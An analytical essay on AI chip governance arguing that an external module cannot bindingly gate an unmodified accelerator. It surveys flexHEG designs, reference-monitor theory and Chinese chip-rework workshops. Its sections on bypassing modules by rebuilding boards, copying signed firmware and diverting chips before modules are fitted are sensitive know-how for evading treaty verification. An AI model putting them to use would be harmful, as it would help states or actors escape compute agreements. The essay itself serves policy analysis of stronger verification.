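# Why a purely external module cannot gate an unmodified AI accelerator

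## The accelerator, the module and what it means to gate a chip

Frontier AI models train and run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's H100. A large training run needs thousands of them and very few firms can make them, so most proposals for verifying an international agreement on AI focus on the chips. Some proposals would have inspectors track and visit them. Others would fit each chip with hardware that limits its use, and several of these put the hardware in an external module, a separate device that sits next to an accelerator of ordinary design. Modules could be introduced quickly because they need no new chip design and can be added to existing accelerators, but an accelerator of ordinary design can work without one.

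Suppose two rival states agree to cap the size of training runs. Neither trusts the other's declarations, so each lets the other's technicians fit its accelerators with a sealed module that lets the chip run only while the module holds a current permission. After two years, one government leaves the agreement, sends the inspectors home and keeps a hundred thousand accelerators with the modules still attached. It now wants to use the chips without the modules. Whether it can depends on whether anything in the chip itself prevents this, since the government owns all the parts around the chip and can replace them.

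The literature on AI agreements has not settled the matter. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds off-chip verification in four of them, kill switches in four and licensing through the chip's firmware in three. Koopmanschap and Barten write that off-chip measures might work for chips that lack built-in security, but that it is an open question whether they cover every case. Off-chip verification is also an easier problem than gating, because a device that reports on a chip has less to do than one that must be able to stop it.

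### From the die to the rack

The innermost layer is the die, the single piece of silicon that holds the accelerator's logic. An H100 die has 80 billion transistors, which Petrie (2025) cites in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* to show how little room extra security circuits would take. The package is a housing around the die that connects it to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and to the electrical contacts underneath. The stacks hold the model's weights while the chip works on them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates packaging.

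The package sits on a board, which supplies it with power, a clock signal, firmware and data links. Boards go into trays, which go into racks. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) uses Nvidia's NVL72 rack, which holds 72 accelerators, as its reference system. Each tray has two boards, and each board carries two accelerators, a general-purpose processor and two network cards. Nine switches connect all 72 accelerators over NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between chips, and the network cards connect the rack to the rest of the data centre. A small management controller monitors the hardware over a separate network.

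Parts of this arrangement are public standards. The Open Compute Project, an industry body that publishes data-centre designs, covers the connector, pin functions and power profile of accelerator modules in its *OCP Accelerator Module Design Specification v1.5* (2022). A companion effort, announced in *New Open Accelerator Infrastructure (OAI) Sub-Project to Launch*, extends the scheme to baseboards, trays, chassis and a control module for managing the system.

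To run, a die needs power at the right voltages, a clock to time its steps and a reset signal to start it from a known state. It also needs firmware, the low-level code that sets it up, and then a stream of instructions and data. Most of these inputs are simple. NVIDIA's *PCI Express Pins Description*, which covers the edge connector of a network card, lists supply pins at 12 and 3.3 volts, a reset line, a reference clock, a test interface and a slow management bus. An accelerator's connector is larger and carries far more current, but the kinds of input are the same.

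Firmware is the only input that usually comes with proof of its origin. Many chips have Secure Boot, which lets them run only firmware cryptographically signed by the manufacturer. This check verifies who approved the code but doesn't examine what else is on the board, so its result is the same whether or not a module is present.

### Where a module can attach

Petrie and Aarne discuss the candidate positions in detail. The table lists them from the inside out, along with the power feed, which they and their colleagues had earlier considered as a means of control.

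| Position | What a device there can observe or interrupt | Outside the die? |
|---|---|---|
| A block of circuitry on the die | Instructions and the chip's internal state | No |
| A separate chiplet in the package, or logic in a memory stack | Traffic between die and memory | Yes |
| The power feed on the board | Power draw, and the supply itself | Yes |
| The network card | Traffic to other nodes, and direct reads of accelerator memory | Yes |
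| A spare expansion slot, or the plug-in management module | Board-level measurements, and memory reads over an indirect route | Yes |
| A network switch | Traffic among many accelerators | Yes |

A module's position matters because the amount of data rises steeply towards the die. On an H100, memory traffic runs at about 3 terabytes a second, NVLink at 900 gigabytes and the PCIe connection towards the wider network at 128. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of it would take computing power equal to about 11 per cent of the chip's own for memory traffic, 3 per cent for NVLink and 0.5 per cent for PCIe. These are order-of-magnitude figures, but they explain why Petrie and Aarne prefer the network card as the place for a device that third parties could build.

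In an NVL72, however, a module on the network card controls only the links between racks. The NVLink traffic among the 72 accelerators goes through its own switches and never reaches the card, so a single rack can go on computing by itself. A device in a spare slot is even easier to install, but it provides a weaker view because it sits off the main data path and a skilled owner could falsify the readings that reach it.

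### Signatures, nonces and fuses

Nearly every scheme for controlling chips uses the same few techniques from cryptography and circuit design. A digital signature uses a pair of mathematically related keys. The holder of the private key computes a signature from a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message and the key. Changing even one character of the message makes the signature invalid. A licence is a signed message that permits a chip to run for a limited time or do a limited amount of work. The chip needs only the public key to check a licence, so an owner who reads out everything stored on the chip still cannot create one.

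An owner could copy one genuine licence and present it every day, and its signature would be valid each time. A nonce, a number used only once, prevents this. The chip generates a new number for each licence and accepts only a licence that the authority has signed for that number. Petrie estimates that a random 128-bit number has around a 10⁻²⁵ chance of repeating one from an earlier licence, even after tens of trillions of licences.

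Fuses and antifuses store information that nobody can later erase. A fuse on a chip begins as a connection, and a strong current permanently breaks it. An antifuse begins as a gap, and a high voltage turns it into a permanent connection. Each holds one bit, and together they can store a serial number, a key, a count of used licences or a mark that the chip must never run again.

### The flexHEG proposal

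The most fully developed design for a module of this kind is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It dates to an August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, which required that there be "no technically viable means to bypass the check" short of making the device permanently inoperable. A three-part study for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency followed in April 2025.

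The design has two main parts, a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer that *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) places "between the AI chip and the rest of the world". It monitors what goes in and out, checks this against a set of rules, and signs certificates that the owner can show to others. Its design would be open to inspection, so that countries that do not trust one another could all examine it. The secure enclosure surrounds the chip and the processor and either reveals tampering or reacts to it. In the stronger version, which Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, the guarantee processor sits on the only path through which instructions and data reach the accelerator. It can then treat the accelerator as a black box and block the flow as well as monitor it.

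Petrie and Aarne distinguish four ways of adding such functions, and the differences among them largely decide what an owner can undo.

Integrated hardware is designed into the die or the board. It gives the best security and the best access to data, but it is slow to deploy. New designs would take an estimated one to four years, and it would take a further 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stopped mattering for frontier work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

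Retrofitted hardware comes from a separate manufacturer and is added to finished accelerators, for example as a replacement network card. It needs less from the chip's designer, but Petrie and Aarne concede that an attacker may be able to decouple it from the accelerator more easily. They rely on the enclosure to compensate for this.

Firmware changes reprogram processors already on the chip. Nvidia's accelerators reportedly contain 10 to 40 small cores for management tasks, some with full access to the chip's memory controllers. The manufacturer must sign such firmware, so outsiders cannot add it without the manufacturer's cooperation.

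Software changes run on the host computer and produce signed records of the code and data that a developer loaded. Nvidia's support for these records covered a single node when Petrie and Aarne wrote. According to VentureBeat, the company's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced at CES 2026, is the first platform to extend that support across a whole rack. A record can then cover more, but a developer can still avoid producing one by running different software.

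Little of this exists as a finished product. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for feasibility and placed enforcement hardware among the least mature. He adds that nobody has yet published an account of how much performance a chip loses when all its traffic passes through a guarantee processor.

### Unmodified, gate, binding

An accelerator is unmodified if nothing has been added to its silicon or firmware to make it depend on the module. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) proposed new firmware that would disable existing chips unless they had an unused licence from a regulator, and judged from public documents that the H100 already has the security features this requires. A chip with this firmware would count as modified even though its silicon was unchanged, because the code enforcing the licence would run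 on the die. Petrie warns that without hardware changes the scheme remains open to physical attack.

To gate an accelerator is to let it work only when the module permits. A gate is binding if it still holds after the owner has replaced everything outside the die. This test is strict because the government in the opening example has the time and the engineers to obtain a new board, firmware storage, cables and even a new package. A gate that fails the test may still take the owner months of work to defeat, so it can be useful without being binding. On-die cooperation means any function in the die that makes the die's operation depend on the module.

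The interim flexHEG report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), prefers a separate processor because it is easier to audit, but lists as a major drawback that supply-chain interception or tampering could yield "unrestricted accelerator chips". A footnote makes an exception for accelerators that are cryptographically paired with a particular processor and cannot operate without it, which would be a form of on-die cooperation.

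### Whether a chip runs, and what it runs

Gating can serve two aims. One is to decide whether a chip runs at all. For this, the module needs no information about the workload. It checks a licence or the date, then allows or blocks operation. Petrie and colleagues mention cutting the accelerator's outside communications or throttling its power as non-destructive ways to block operation.

The other aim is to decide what the chip may run, for instance to permit everyday use but refuse any training run above an agreed size. For this, the module needs true information about the work. Petrie and Aarne give a worked example for a cap on training compute. Each interlock keeps a log, for the data it holds, of how many operations each accelerator has contributed, and sends this log ahead of any data it passes on. The receiving interlock adds new sources to its own log and, for a source already listed,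 keeps the higher figure. Suppose one accelerator performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. A running total would count the original 2,000 twice and reach 5,000, whereas the itemised log gives the correct 3,000.

An owner could also try to get around the log by saving a half-trained model, carrying it out and bringing it back as fresh data. The proposed remedy is to delay any incoming data that nobody can vouch for. With a cap of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ operations would take at least 30 months.

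A gate on whether the chip runs fails if the owner removes the module or imitates its permission. A gate on what the chip runs fails in the same cases, because a module that cannot stop the chip cannot block a workload. It also fails if the owner leaves the module in place but gives it false information about the workload.

Reporting on past use is easier than both, because a module that only issues certificates does not need to control anything. An owner who removes it keeps a working chip but can no longer prove compliance. That may be enough to deter owners who want to keep proving compliance from removing the module.

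### Covert and overt adversaries

How much a gate must withstand depends on whether the owner minds being caught. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to escape detection. Petrie and Aarne put domestic AI developers in this class, citing as precedent Volkswagen's rigged emissions tests, which involved dozens of employees. States under treaty verification also belong in this class, and may have hundreds of specialists. The need for secrecy limits both. Each additional person may talk, each altered device may turn up in a random inspection, and only so many accelerators can plausibly go missing.

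For this kind of opponent, evidence of tampering is a strong deterrent. Ansari argues that such evidence is the right standard for governance hardware in general, by analogy with International Atomic Energy Agency inspections. The analogy holds as long as the inspected state wants to stay in the agreement.

An overt adversary breaks the treaty openly, so a broken seal gives the other side no new information. Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as a reliable last resort because, when every chip is in a monitored facility, the operator can cut the power from a single point. In an open breach, however, the state that hosts the facility can take over that point too. Petrie and Aarne conclude that guarantees about future use require an enclosure that disables the accelerator before anyone can defeat the controls, and they expect that such a state could assign thousands of technical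 experts to defeating them.

Petrie likewise treats the overt state as the more ambitious threat. His off-switch is designed mainly to stop a clandestine non-state project with about a billion dollars, and its main purpose is to prevent unauthorised use of chips in quantities of 10,000 or more. A thief who wants a model's weights may need to defeat only one device, but a state that wants its computing power back must free thousands or millions of accelerators. Whether leaving the agreement is worthwhile for that state therefore depends on the success rate and on the equipment and hours each chip requires.

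## The argument that an external module can always be left out

The time and equipment that each chip requires matter only if an unmodified accelerator can work without its module in the first place. A short argument shows that it can. The argument assumes almost nothing about the module and relies instead on what the die needs in order to run:

1. The die responds only to the signals at its contacts: power, clock, reset, firmware, instructions and data.
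2. An ordinary board, with no module on it, supplies signals under which the die works fully.
3. Nothing in those signals depends on a secret that only the module holds.
4. Therefore whoever owns the die can supply such signals without the module, and the module's gate is not binding.

The premise about ordinary boards is documented for today's accelerators, which manufacturers designed, tested and sold for boards that had no module. The premise about secrets follows from the definition of "unmodified", because a die that checked for a secret in the module would contain a function that makes it depend on the module. The premise about contacts has one exception, because physical force, such as burning the die, can affect it without sending it any signal to process.

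### The die as a function

A small formal version makes clear what the argument uses. Let D be the die. At each step t it has a state sₜ, which covers everything stored on it, including any fuses. It receives an input xₜ, which covers everything that arrives at its contacts, including the supply voltage. It then produces an output yₜ and moves to a new state:

(yₜ, sₜ₊₁) = D(sₜ, xₜ)

On the approved board, a board B and a module M together supply the die's inputs, and M blocks some of them when it has no valid licence. The licence has no other effect. On a rebuilt board, the inputs come from another source, B′, which contains no module. Suppose the die starts in the same state s₀ on both boards, and B′ sends the same inputs that B and M send while a licence is in force. At the first step, the state and input are the same on both boards, so the output and new state are too. The same reasoning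 applies to every later step, so the die performs the same computation on both boards, however long it runs.

Suppose a simple die adds the two numbers on its data contacts whenever its power contact is live, and an external module switches on the power only on licensed days. On a licensed day, the die adds 2 and 3 and outputs 5. If someone wires a battery to the power contact in place of the module, the die outputs 5 on unlicensed days too.

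In practice, B′ need not copy the approved board exactly. An owner who wants to train a forbidden model will send inputs that the approved board would have blocked. B′ only has to supply inputs that let the die do useful work, and an ordinary board does this for any workload the chip can run.

The argument would fail if the owner could not build B′ because some input required knowledge the owner lacked. An input can depend on a secret and still be copied. The signature on a firmware file, for example, depends on the manufacturer's private key, but it is the same at every start, so the owner can copy it along with the file. An input is impossible to imitate only if the die sends out a fresh nonce and runs only after receiving a reply computed from that nonce and a key inside the module. An unmodified die has no circuit to check such a reply, so the owner can supply every input it needs without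 the module.

An owner with the right tools could also remove a lock from the silicon, but that requires changing D itself, on each chip separately. Replacing the board changes only x, and one new board design works for every chip of that model. Petrie and Aarne expect that tampering with logic on the chip would require advanced tools such as a focused ion beam machine, which cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale. A state with such machines may still be able to defeat a lock on the die, but replacing the board is not enough to do so.

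### Power, clock, firmware and data

The simplest module controls the chip's power. It checks a licence and then closes a switch, or it limits the current so that the chip can work only slowly. But the die works equally well with any regulator that supplies the right voltages and enough current. For accelerators in the Open Compute Project's format, an engineer can use public documents as a starting point for designing a replacement board. Better cryptography would make a false licence harder to obtain, but an owner who has installed another regulator no longer needs a licence.

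A module on the clock or reset line could stop the chip in a similar way, but both signals are simple to generate. Varying the clock's timing in a secret pattern would not make the module harder to replace, because an unmodified die advances one step with each pulse and does not check the pattern, so an ordinary oscillator's regular clock works just as well.

A module that stores the chip's firmware is more promising, because it holds information the owner may not have. It could release the firmware at start-up only under a valid licence. But Secure Boot would accept a copy of the firmware, because the copy has the same valid signature as the original. For an accelerator already on the market, a copy would not be hard to find, because ordinary boards outside the agreement carry the same firmware.

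Petrie and Aarne consider a stronger version of this idea. An enclosure around the accelerator would generate a secret key from its own physical properties, so that opening the enclosure would destroy the key. The key would decrypt something the accelerator cannot run without, such as its firmware or its tuned coefficients, which are settings that adjust the hardware so that it works properly. They doubt that this would stop a sophisticated adversary. An adversary who acquired the firmware once could use it to unlock all their devices, and a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it. A secret shared by every chip of a model therefore makes the premise about secrets false only until the first leak. If the settings differed from chip to chip, the owner would have to recover them one chip at a time, but the die would still accept them from any source.

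The argument also applies to the flexHEG interlock, which sits on the accelerator's data links. The interlock controls the only path into the accelerator because the approved board is wired that way, but the die's ports accept traffic from any device that follows the same protocol. Petrie and Aarne favour the network card partly because operators can exchange it for one from another manufacturer, as Amazon is doing in its NVL72 systems. They make a similar point about the plug-in management module, which operators can replace without replacing the motherboard. The same interchangeability makes it easier for an owner to return to an ordinary card.

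Encryption complicates the case of data links because it can make data unreadable without the modules. In the protocol that Petrie and Aarne propose for forming a cluster, each guarantee processor generates a session key, encrypts it for the approved processors that will receive its data, and sends it to them. An accelerator without a module could not read this traffic or join the cluster. Its owner could also lose any model whose weights exist only in encrypted form, since the keys are in the modules. But an owner who removes the modules from ten thousand accelerators can connect them with ordinary links and train on unencrypted data, because the chips themselves do not need the modules to run.

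Designers could also place the module inside the package. Petrie and Aarne suggest that future memory stacks might contain small processors to serve as such modules, partly because high-bandwidth memory is difficult to make and all leading accelerators need it. To leave the module out, an owner would have to obtain other memory and mount the die with it in a new package. That is much harder than replacing a card, but the die's memory contacts still work with any stack that gives the same responses.

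Petrie and colleagues note that designers could combine several methods of control to make enforcement more robust. A module that controlled both the power and the data links would stop an owner who had bypassed only one of them, but not an owner who built a new board, because x already stands for all the inputs together and the new board supplies all of them.

A better module doesn't change this result either. Petrie and colleagues describe several ways to strengthen their secure processor, such as formal verification, an open design that others can compare with scans of finished chips, and three processors from different manufacturers that vote on each action. While the processor is in place, these measures make it harder to deceive and harder to backdoor. But B′ contains no module, so an owner who builds it never has to defeat the module's protections, and the same B′ works whatever module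 the inspectors chose.

### Diversion before the module is fitted

Some owners will not need to remove the module because it will never have been attached. When the module is a separate part, the accelerator exists for some time without it. One plant makes the die, another may package it, an assembler mounts it on a board, and only then does someone add the module. A chip that leaves the supply chain before this last step is an ordinary accelerator and will run on an ordinary board.

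Petrie and colleagues concede this drawback when they put their secure processor on a separate chip. Petrie and Aarne explain that a processor on the main die would make diversion harder because every die would have it from the start. It would be part of the same mask, the pattern from which the factory prints the circuits. They expect retrofitted hardware, by contrast, to need additional supply-chain security.

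Chips that are already in use can go for years between manufacture and being fitted with a module. Suppose a government owns 100,000 accelerators when it signs an agreement, declares 90,000 of them and hides the rest. Inspectors fit modules to the declared accelerators, and every module works as intended. The government still has 10,000 accelerators without modules, which it kept without breaking a seal or involving a factory.

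Diversion therefore suits a covert adversary. The declared chips pass every inspection, and even an enclosure that destroys the accelerator when opened offers no protection, because the diverted chip was never inside one. Accounting can reveal diversion by comparing the number of dies the factory produced with the numbers of modules fitted and chips scrapped. Petrie and colleagues call for all parties to monitor the supply chain of the enclosures and secure processors, possibly through random inspections. Their stated purpose is to let everyone trust that the processors are genuine. Accounting for bare accelerators is a further task, and for chips sold before the agreement it would depend on sales records and intelligence.

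Cryptographic pairing, the exception that Petrie and colleagues allow, makes the premise about secrets false, because a thief who took a paired accelerator without its processor would have a chip that doesn't work. They list how to pair separate components securely as an open research question. If an accelerator runs freely until it is paired, anyone who diverts it before then still gets a working chip.

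### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the work of an expert panel for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, even though any of them might write a hostile program. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what the user may do. According to the study, the mechanism that carries out these checks must be tamperproof, must always be invoked, and must be small enough to analyze and test completely.

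His example of failure was the Honeywell HIS 635 computer and its operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs read and wrote files by calling the operating system, most of which ran with this check suspended, so the mechanism was not always invoked. Counting the operating system as part of the mechanism would have made the mechanism far too large to analyse completely, because the operating system contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

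An external module can do well on two of Anderson's requirements. Its designers can keep it small, as the flexHEG proposals intend, and put it in its own strong enclosure. But it fails the requirement that the mechanism always be invoked. In a shared computer, a user's program cannot skip the check because the processor that runs the program also applies the check. An unmodified accelerator runs its instructions whether or not a module has examined them, so the owner can bypass the module without damaging it by running the chip on another board.

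One could also describe the failure by counting the board's wiring as part of the mechanism, since the wiring sends the traffic through the module. The mechanism would then always be in use on an intact board, but it would no longer be tamperproof. Anderson (1972) wrote in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* that nobody can guarantee the integrity of a mechanism that people can alter by program or by hand. Either way, something must stop the owner from rewiring the board.

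Anderson stated that the reference monitor concept presupposes adequate physical security for the system, which he treated as outside the concept. The assumption was reasonable for the Air Force, which owned the building and the machine, while the hostile user had only a terminal. In an agreement on AI chips, however, the possible adversary owns the building, the machine and the tools. Anderson also warned that a system has little chance of being made secure later if it was not designed for security from the start. His evidence came from operating systems with patched-on controls, so it does not prove anything about accelerators, but the difficulty has a similar source in that the original design contains no point through which every use must pass.

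### A cloud controller for unprotected accelerators

*Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale* (Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) describes a data-centre design that follows the same plan as a flexHEG module and shows what an external guard can achieve. The design is for customers who rent computing power but do not trust the cloud provider. Some newer chips have trusted execution environments, isolated areas that keep code and data safe from the operator of the machine, but many accelerators do not. The design therefore puts a separate device, the security controller, between these accelerators and everything else in the data centre.

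A customer first lists the processors, accelerators and storage needed for a job. The controller checks that the unprotected accelerators are free and resets them to their factory configuration, which removes anything an earlier customer or the provider might have left. It then collects signed reports on the state of all the equipment and sends them to the customer, who checks them before any confidential data arrives. The customer and the controller agree on a secret key. From then on, the controller decrypts data on its way to the accelerators and encrypts the data that comes back. It also keeps a table of which accelerators belong to which job, and blocks traffic between different jobs. When the job ends, it resets the accelerators again.

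By the usual measures, this is a good module. Dhar and colleagues found that its data-handling circuit would occupy 0.46 square millimetres in a 28-nanometre process, an older and cheaper generation of chipmaking. They calculated that one circuit could serve up to 2,236 accelerators running an image-recognition model, though the number of available connections would allow fewer in practice. The controller slowed AI, database and file-storage workloads by 1.5 to 5 per cent on average.

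None of this protects the accelerators from someone who can reach the cables. Dhar and colleagues state that a physical attacker can bypass the controller, for example by connecting the unprotected devices directly to one another. They propose placing the controller and the accelerators together in a container with pressure and vibration sensors. When the sensors detect tampering, a reset wipes both, so an intruder finds no customer data.

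The reset works well for confidentiality because it erases the customer's data, and a customer who sees a bad report can refuse to send any more. But a gate needs a different response, since the reset leaves the accelerator empty, in its factory configuration and fully functional, which is exactly the condition in which an owner who had left an agreement would want it. That owner also has its own data and programs and does not need a customer to supply them. To make the container part of a gate, its designers would have to replace the reset with a response that permanently disables the chip.

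HETEE, an earlier design that Dhar and colleagues discuss, extended the idea to firmware storage. Its designers removed the memory chip from which each host computer starts and connected the security controller in its place, so that the controller could monitor the start-up. This gave the controller a stronger position than it would have had on the data links alone. But the processor accepted start-up code from whatever was connected there, so a technician could reverse the change by putting a memory chip back.

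### Four premises that could be denied

The argument shows that an owner can run the chip without the module. In practice, the owner needs four conditions to hold to do this. A defender of external modules can accept every step of the argument and still deny that one of these conditions holds.

Removing the module may be too expensive. The function D does not include prices, but a real owner has to design boards, buy parts, pay skilled workers and accept that some chips will break during rework. If these costs came close to the price of new accelerators, the module could deter removal even though it is not binding. How the costs compare depends on the number of chips, because the owner designs the new board once but has to move every chip. High removal costs do not deter diversion, since a diverted chip has no module to remove.

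The chip may not work after being moved to a replacement board. The formal version of the argument assumed that the die and its starting state were the same on both boards. An enclosure that reliably destroyed the die when opened would make that assumption false, and no replacement board would help. The module could then gate even an unmodified chip, because the owner could not reach the die to give it another source of signals, but the gate would be only as reliable as the enclosure.

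Someone may notice that the module has been removed, and the owner may care about that. The function does not represent whether removal leaves traces, but seals, cameras and inspections can make it visible. The risk of detection is a serious obstacle for a covert adversary but not for an overt one.

Finally, the die may need a secret to run. This denial drops the assumption that the accelerator is unmodified, and it changes D so that the inputs from an ordinary board are no longer enough. The owner can then remove the module openly, at no cost and without damaging anything, but the chip will not run. Of the four denials, only this one can also make a diverted chip useless, if the die needs the secret from the moment it leaves the factory.

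## What it takes to rebuild the board or the package

How hard it is to leave out a module depends mainly on how close the module is to the die. An owner can remove a module on a network card by pulling out the card. If the module is soldered to the accelerator's board, the owner has to move the package to another board. If it is inside the package, the owner has to take the package apart without breaking the die.

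Much of the evidence about this kind of work comes from China. The United States has banned sales of Nvidia's best data-centre chips there since 2022, and the shortage has created a trade in repairing and rebuilding them. The workshops in this trade do much of the same physical work that removing a verification module would require, so their prices and volumes give some idea of what removal would cost.

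### Unplugging a card or a tray

Data-centre operators routinely replace failed cards and trays, and manufacturers make them removable. The job takes a trained server technician with ordinary tools. In a liquid-cooled rack, the technician also has to reconnect the coolant lines without leaks. Other likely problems are damaged connectors and software that needs new settings before it accepts the replacement part.

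A network card is easy to replace, because any ordinary card for the same slot already has the right connector and its own firmware. If the module is part of the server, the owner can move the accelerators, still on their boards, to a server without one. That server must supply enough power and cooling, and it also needs fast links between chips if the owner wants to train large models. An NVLink switch with a built-in module would be harder to replace, because an ordinary network switch cannot do the same job. But racks that Nvidia sold before an agreement contain NVLink switches without modules.

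There is one report of such a move on a large scale. In December 2025, The Information reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had built a new model using thousands of chips that had been dismantled overseas and brought into China, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*, which summarises an AFP article. Nvidia told The Information that it had seen no evidence of smuggling and called such claims far-fetched. Such a move would not be technically surprising, though, because taking servers apart and setting them up elsewhere is ordinary work.

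### Moving a package to another board

Thousands of solder joints hidden under an accelerator's package connect it to the board. To move the package, a workshop needs equipment to heat it evenly and position it accurately, an X-ray machine to inspect the new joints, and a server to test the result under load. Electronics factories and specialist repair shops have such equipment. The skill is mostly controlling the heat, since a large package can warp, and some joints may then fail to form. Too much heat or force can also tear contacts off the package or damage the parts inside.

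According to an engineering article in I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication, the yield of such work depends on package type, board design, flux, underfill and corner glue, among other factors. Underfill is a resin that fills the gap under a package and strengthens its joints. Module designers could use more resin and glue to make removal harder, but this would also make legitimate repairs harder.

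The new board has to do more than a replacement card does. An H100 can draw about 700 watts at roughly one volt, so the board must deliver several hundred amperes and hold the voltage steady when the load changes suddenly. It must also carry the NVLink signals with very little distortion, provide the firmware, and let a cooler press evenly on the package. An owner can avoid designing one by reusing an ordinary board from an accelerator whose package has failed. This works for a few chips, but a large fleet would need newly made boards.

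The best evidence on data-centre chips is a Reuters investigation, published by BNN Bloomberg as *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). Around a dozen small companies in China offered to repair advanced Nvidia chips, mainly H100s and the older A100s. One company in Shenzhen, which had repaired gaming processors for 15 years, started on AI chips in late 2024 and by July 2025 was repairing up to 500 a month. It charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $2,800) per chip and had a test room with space for 256 servers. A second company could repair up to 200 a month and charged about 10 per cent of a chip's original price.

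These companies diagnose and repair faults in circuit boards and memory, and replace broken parts. Some jobs are as simple as fixing a fan, so the prices do not show what it costs to move a package. The Reuters report gives no success rate, but it does show that skilled firms can work on these boards without the manufacturer's help, and that customers pay for the result. Nvidia told Reuters that using restricted products without approved hardware, software and support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". However, Nvidia has a commercial reason to discourage unofficial repairs, and its claim is hard to reconcile with the volume of trade that Reuters found.

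Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown* relays a report by the trade newspaper Digitimes that Chinese firms were stripping used A100 and H100 cards to build custom systems for inference (running finished models). Buyers accepted these systems despite their declining reliability. An owner who leaves an agreement may have to accept this too, because a rebuilt chip can pass its first test and still fail earlier than a new one.

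Gaming cards provide clearer evidence that a processor can be moved to a different board. In videos from Chinese factories, workers and machines take the processor and memory chips off Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090 cards and mount them on narrower boards that fit into servers. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* describes robotic arms, automated soldering and visual inspection. The new boards have a different cooler and take power at the other end, but the processors work as before.

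The scale of this work is less certain. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked video exposes how industrial-scale Chinese factories are dismantling RTX 5090s* estimates that factories probably convert thousands of cards a day, but Playtech's *Mii de plăci video Nvidia RTX 5090, dezmembrate în fabrici din China* cautions that the number of cards is unknown and that nobody has independently verified all the details of the footage. Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards* gives a more specific figure for an earlier generation of cards, which covers one factory's output in one month.

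Workshops have also added memory to Nvidia's cards. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* reports prices of up to $5,500 for refurbished cards with 48 gigabytes, twice the usual amount. In December 2025, a Chinese technician claimed that workshops were doubling the memory of the RTX 5080 to 32 gigabytes. Maruccia, in *Modders are upgrading Nvidia RTX 5080 cards to 32GB of VRAM*, thinks they probably use information from a 2022 hack of Nvidia, which would mean the leak was still making this work easier three years later.

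Converting a gaming card is only partly comparable to rebuilding an H100 board. A gaming card's memory chips are separate parts on the board, so a factory has to move each one, whereas the H100's memory is inside the package and moves with it. But the H100's package is larger and more fragile, and an RTX 5090 has no NVLink. The conversions therefore show that outsiders can reproduce power delivery, memory connections and cooling at scale, but not that they can build a board that supports the fast links large training runs need.

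Repairs to single cards show the limits of a small workshop. In Tom's Hardware's *Dead RTX 5090 with a cracked PCB gets urgent surgery*, an independent technician reseated the processor of a cracked card, replaced a memory chip twice and repaired broken connections by hand. The card then passed its stress tests, but this was about as much as anyone can do to such a board without a factory. Another repairer, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *'Never in your life buy a 5090 Founders Edition'* (2025), could not buy a replacement for a broken connector that joins two parts of the card. Lacking such a part could stop an owner with ten accelerators, but one with ten thousand could pay a factory to make it.

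### Taking the package apart

A module inside the package could be a chiplet, which is a small separate chip mounted next to the accelerator die, or part of a memory stack. A chiplet is an obstacle only if something the die needs passes through it. If it only observes the die, the owner can leave it in place and ignore it. The owner has the most work to do when the memory traffic or the outside data links run through the module, because the die then has to be given a new set of connections.

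In most large accelerators, the die and the memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon or other material with very fine wiring. Tiny solder joints called microbumps connect the die and stacks to the interposer, and larger joints connect the interposer to the base of the package. Underfill surrounds the joints. *Module Stress Correlation for 2.5D TSV-based Heterogeneous Package* (2025), a paper from the packaging company Amkor, reports that these assemblies undergo intense thermal and mechanical stress, and that cracks in the underfill between the interposer and the base are a common failure. These cracks can break the electrical connections. Taking the package apart would add heat and force to an assembly already prone to cracking.

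Laboratories open such packages to look for faults, but they usually don't need the parts to work afterwards. An owner would have to remove the die without damaging it, clean its contacts, and mount it with functioning memory on a new interposer made for that die. This takes a semiconductor packaging plant with cleanrooms and precise bonding machines, and engineers who have worked with similar packages. The new package must reproduce thousands of memory connections, deliver the same current as the old one, and conduct heat away equally well.

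The one documented claim that people have recovered parts from packages for reuse comes from *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. It describes a way around the US ban on exporting high-bandwidth memory to China. Companies placed Samsung memory stacks in a package with a cheap logic die, which made the shipment legal, and buyers in China could then desolder the memory. SemiAnalysis thought the suppliers had used weak, low-temperature solder so that the stacks would come off easily. In September 2025, it wrote in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) that it believed this trade had stopped.

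If the claim is right, memory stacks can survive removal from a package designed to be taken apart. This is weak evidence about ordinary packages, which manufacturers build to last. The buyers also needed only the memory and could throw away the die, but an owner removing a module needs the die to survive.

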